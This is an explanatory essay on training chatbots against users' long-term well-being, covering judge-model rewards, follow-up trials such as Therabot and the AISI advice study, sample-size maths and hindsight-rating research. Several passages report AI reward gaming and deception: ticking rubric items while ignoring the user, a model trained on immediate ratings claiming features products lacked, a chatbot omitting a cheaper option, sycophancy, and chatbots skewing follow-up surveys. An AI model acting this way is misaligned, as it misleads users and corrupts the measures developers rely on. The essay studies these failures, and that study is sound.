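If a chatbot is rewarded with scores from a judge model that imitates expert ratings, it can learn whatever the judge wrongly rates as good practice. Results from Shi and colleagues show what such a score could miss, although they did not train on one. They had GPT-4o grade counselling replies using questions from *CounselBench*. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1 after training on the large ShareGPT dataset.

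| Version | Counselling quality (1 to 5) | Honesty under pressure | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.55 | 68% | 68% |
| Warm tone throughout | 4.49 | 57% | 59% |
| Tone matched to the request | 3.32 | 72% | 58% |

A developer who selected on counselling quality would choose the uniformly warm version without noticing that it had become less honest, because the score covers only counselling replies. That version may well have written better counselling replies, since warmth suits many of the questions, but GPT-4o's grades may overstate the gain because model judges in the original study graded too generously.

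A detailed rubric is harder to satisfy with endearments than a single question about empathy, but it creates new shortcuts. If the rubric includes points for asking about safety, naming a crisis line and mentioning that the chatbot is an AI, a model can learn to include all three in a reply that ignores what the person said.

New expert ratings are the best defence against errors in the judge. Suppose the judge's average score rises from 3.4 to 4.2 during training, while the average from a new panel that doesn't know which replies are from earlier in training rises only from 3.4 to 3.6. Then 0.6 of the 0.8-point gain appears only in the judge's scores, and the developer should stop training and correct the judge. This check can't detect a preference that all the experts share, because the new ratings would rise with the judge's even if users were no better off.

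## Longer-term user outcomes as the target

Developers have to find out whether users are better off by asking or observing them after the conversation ends. Anderson and colleagues want developers to train on the results too. They propose that every provider offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimized for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply.

### The argument for a well-being mode

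The argument is that raters' immediate judgements work well for a summary or a piece of code, but less well for advice about a marriage, where the answer a user wants to hear often differs from the one that serves her best. Training on those judgements then favours the pleasing answer, and commercial goals such as retention add to the pressure. Anderson and colleagues contrast chatbots trained this way with mentors and therapists, whom people trust partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things.

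They argue that current training settles three questions by default:

- *When* does the developer judge success? At present, at the end of the turn. A well-being mode would look at later regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals.
- *Whose* interests count? At present, only the current user's. A well-being mode would add limits on harm to other people.
- *How* should the chatbot behave? At present, it complies unless a safety rule applies. In a well-being mode, the user would choose its role and could overrule its objections.

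The experiments on affirming advice support the claim that people prefer replies that may serve them badly, but nobody has measured how often this happens in everyday use. Another possible objection is that product features and instructions would be enough without new training. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep working against such features. That is plausible, although the balanced prompt in FIGS reduced sycophancy without any training.

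### Choosing an outcome

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to tell his wife about a debt he has hidden from her. He tells her, and they argue for a week. Three months later they have a repayment plan.

| Outcome | What the developer asks | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mood next week | How have you felt over the past few days? | Worse than before |
| Symptoms after a month | A standard anxiety questionnaire | Could go either way |
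| Loneliness after a month | How often do you feel alone? | Depends on how she took it |
| His considered verdict after three months | Looking back, was it the right decision? | Probably yes |

Rewarding a chatbot for the user's mood a week later would teach it to advise users to stay silent. Anderson and colleagues suggest evaluating whole studies with established questionnaires, such as the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, together with questions about the particular decision. General life satisfaction is useful because a single conversation can't easily inflate it, but for the same reason most conversations will barely change it.

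Philosophers disagree about what well-being is. Some equate it with feeling good, others with living well or developing one's abilities. Anderson and colleagues do not commit to one theory, but they point out that a woman in labour or an athlete in training may be in pain and still be glad of what she is doing. A developer eventually has to take a position, because a reward is a single number and someone must decide how much a bad week counts against a better year. Developers could partly solve this by letting users name their own goal at the start and asking them about it later. This would not protect the wife, because the score doesn't include her answers.

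### Choosing a delay

Whether warmth is rewarded can depend on when users are surveyed. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots immediately lifted mood by 2.5 percentage points more than cold versions did, but the benefit did not last, so a same-day survey would have rewarded warmth but one at the end of the month would not. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) also reports an immediate lift in mood and leaves open whether such conversations lead to lasting change.

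How much a short follow-up misses depends on how much the later days matter. If each day counts γ times as much as the day before, the share of the total weight that falls after day N is

share missed = γ^(N + 1)

With γ = 0.9, a follow-up covering the first week misses 43% of the outcome and one covering a month misses 4%. With γ = 0.99, which treats next month as nearly as important as this one, the month-long follow-up still misses 73%. Waiting longer captures more of the outcome, but the measurement also reflects more of the other events in the person's life, such as a new job or a bereavement.

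### Choosing a comparison

People often seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve whatever they do. A trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, shows how much this matters. According to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to four weeks with Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The table gives the average change on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

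| | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 | −3.7 |

People on the waitlist improved by more than 40% as much as the chatbot users, so without a control group the researchers would have credited the chatbot with too much of the 6.1-point fall. The remaining difference still benefited users. Anxiety also fell more with Therabot, by 0.84 standard deviations after four weeks, and only seven people dropped out.

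Comparing the chatbot with a waitlist cannot show which part of the treatment worked. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, so hope may have helped, and the daily prompts to use it may have helped too. Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. A developer who used these symptom scores as a reward would give the chatbot credit for the staff's work.

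Other researchers have chosen comparisons that better isolate the cause of any effect. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. Comparing the two chatbot groups tests the therapeutic design, while comparing ChatGPT with questionnaires alone tests whether an ordinary chatbot helps at all. *Safety and User Experience*, a trial of the self-help chatbot Woebot, compared a version that used generative AI with one that followed fixed rules, so the two differed mainly in that respect.

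### Advice that people followed

The largest trial of ordinary advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the chatbot's instructions differed between these groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a second survey.

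By the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed it. On a combined score from ten questionnaires, the advice groups were 0.09 points below the hobby group immediately after the conversation and 0.02 points below it at follow-up. The follow-up difference could easily be due to chance. Well-being in all groups had returned roughly to where it started.

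The trial found that personal advice did no more for well-being than a chat about hobbies, but it had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how either compares with no conversation. It also tested a single conversation, mostly about moderately serious problems, with an extra filter that replaced harmful replies. Anderson and colleagues cite the result to support new training, but Luettgau and colleagues never varied how the model was trained, so training for approval may not be why the advice brought no lasting gain.

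Better outcomes among people who follow advice may not mean the advice was good. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 points at follow-up, but in the hobby group, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions also improved more than the others, by 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better later. A reward model trained on such records would learn to detect motivated users and give high scores to whatever the chatbot told them.

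### How many people a developer needs

Random assignment solves that problem, but small effects need large groups. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided threshold of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If one conversation shifts a well-being score by 0.05 standard deviations,

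n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

An effect as large as Therabot's on anxiety would need only about 22 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

The developer also has to allow for people who don't answer. The British trial, which paid participants more for the second survey than for the first, had a 95% response rate. At that rate, the developer would need about 6,600 people per group to get 6,300 answers. In a survey of Character.AI users described in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 people, or 37%, answered again about a year later. With that response rate, the developer would need nearly 17,000 people per group.

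Measuring everyone beforehand reduces the number of people needed. Adjusting for the first score multiplies n by (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between people's scores before and after. With r = 0.9, about 1,200 people per group are enough. This helps explain how Luettgau and colleagues, with fewer than 1,000 people in each group, could detect a difference of 0.05 points (interval 0.01 to 0.08) between people whose chatbot had personal information about them and people whose chatbot didn't.

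A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find that many volunteers, so it could compare two finished versions of a chatbot on later outcomes. Training is harder because it has to distinguish between thousands of individual replies. Suppose one reply leaves people 0.05 standard deviations better off than another. If the developer compares one person who received each reply and labels the reply with the better outcome as preferred, the label will be right about 51% of the time. A reward model would need an enormous number of these noisy labels to learn from them, and it may first pick up stronger patterns, such as which users were going to improve anyway.

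### Passing credit back to a reply

Even a clear outcome comes after dozens of replies and perhaps several other conversations. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, which differ mainly in cost.

The easiest approach is to score single replies for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as tolerating uncertainty, considering another person's point of view, and keeping support separate from endorsement. One example is a user who repeatedly asks about a love interest's ambiguous messages. Telling the user once that the other person is probably busy is harmless, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. A judge could score each reply immediately, much as it would score expert criteria, but researchers would still need to show that high-scoring replies lead to better lives.

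A more expensive method trains a value model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. As in MICA, each reply's reward is the change it causes, in this case the change in the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a well-being score of 50 at the start. If an awkward question from the chatbot lowers the prediction to 49 and its next reply raises it to 54, they earn −1 and +5. Two weeks later, a survey puts the user's actual score at 52, so the developer adds the remaining −2. The total is 2, which is the actual score minus the initial prediction. Since the chatbot can't affect the initial prediction, it still earns the most by improving the actual outcome. If the developer skips the survey to save money, however, the total depends on the last prediction, and the chatbot can earn more by raising that prediction without improving the user's well-being.

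The most expensive method compares whole conversations after their outcomes are known and ranks higher those that led to less regret or greater clarity. It doesn't require assigning credit to each reply, but it does require many people to report their outcomes.

### Rating advice after its consequences

In ordinary feedback, a user rates advice by guessing how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by making false promises. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead showed the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for the rating.

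They tested this in an imaginary shop. A customer needs a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see what each of three televisions offers. After talking to the chatbot, the customer buys one or leaves. In ordinary training, the customer then rates the service. In hindsight training, the customer learns whether the purchase had the required feature before giving a rating. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer and simulated the outcome. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons to train each chatbot.

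True utility, measured separately from ratings, is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When Llama 2 was trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With training on hindsight ratings, its ratings reached only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18.

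The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. This strongly suggests that the timing of feedback matters, at least when the chatbot can lie about something the user will later discover. On a separate test of sycophancy, hindsight training lowered the model's score slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700.

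The method depends on the simulator, though less than one might expect. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18. Liang and colleagues explain that an inaccurate simulator does less harm than a misled customer because the chatbot's sales talk doesn't influence the simulator's errors. But shopping is a favourable case, since a list of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. There is no such list for how the wife in the earlier example will take the news about the debt. The simulator's prediction would be a guess, and the chatbot would learn to give advice that works in the simulated marriage.

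Liang and colleagues also report a case in which their hindsight-trained chatbot failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. The customer would learn afterwards that it had adjustable racks, but not that the cheaper one did too. Real people have the same difficulty with personal decisions. If the chatbot advises the man to keep quiet about his debt and his wife hasn't found out a month later, he may report no regret.

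### Influencing the answers

A chatbot trained on users' later answers can raise its reward by changing their views. Asking users once they know the outcome prevents the chatbot from gaining by making false promises about a product, but it could still gain by persuading them that whatever happened was for the best. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right. They might well report less regret a month later, in which case a reward for low regret would favour the sycophantic chatbot.

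A developer can reduce this risk by including outcomes that are harder to exaggerate, such as whether two people are speaking again, and by having someone outside the company ask the questions. Neither step removes the risk, because a chatbot that talks to someone every day can influence what they do as well as what they say.

The chatbot can also influence who answers the survey. Suppose half of its users end up with a well-being score of 60 and half with 40, so the true average is 50. If 80% of the first group answer but only 40% of the second, the average answer is 53.3. That error is a third of a standard deviation, more than six times the effect in the sample-size example. A chatbot could therefore get a higher reward by alienating unhappy users enough that they ignore the survey. The researchers who surveyed Character.AI users applied a Heckman correction, which models who returns and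 adjusts the results, but the correction relies on assumptions that are hard to check. Paying people to answer, as in the British trial, is probably a better remedy.

### Privacy and paternalism

Follow-up surveys could give a company a record of what someone said about their marriage and how depressed they were a month later. To limit this risk, Anderson and colleagues say developers should collect as little as possible, and only from people who opt in. They add that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives, without any such checks. To compare two versions of a chatbot, a company needs only the survey answers and a record of which version each person used. To train on the chatbot's individual replies, it also needs the conversations, which makes training riskier. People who agree to share this data may also differ from those who refuse, although the chatbot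 will advise both.

Anderson and colleagues concede that letting users choose the mode does not remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels can still steer people. They want auditors to check these too. They also suggest that the mode detect patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or lost sleep, point them out, and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. A user might welcome this from a coach she had chosen, but the chatbot can detect such patterns only by tracking her over time, which conflicts with collecting as little data as possible.

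### What developers do now

Retention is the only long-term signal that most companies already have, but it does not measure welfare. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a randomized trial in which an AI therapy tool increased engagement compared with digital workbooks, yet the two groups' anxiety and depression did not differ significantly overall. A company's usage figures also don't show whether people who leave are better off. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey, 108 no longer used chatbots. Some may have found companionship elsewhere, and others may have given up on finding it.

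No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains a chatbot on measurements of users' well-being days or weeks after a conversation. Anderson and colleagues name none, and OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight but gave no way of measuring it. The Therabot researchers measured symptoms carefully, but they trained their chatbot on expert-selected dialogues. Liang and colleagues trained on simulated purchases.

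Anderson and colleagues recommend that developers use follow-ups first for evaluation, and for training only after validating them. A developer could start by giving 6,300 volunteers the current chatbot and another 6,300 a version trained without its empathy reward, then asking both groups a month later how they were. The same trial could test scores that are easier to collect, such as judges' ratings of appropriateness. If judges rated one version higher but its users were no better off, the developer would have a reason to distrust those ratings before training on them any further.
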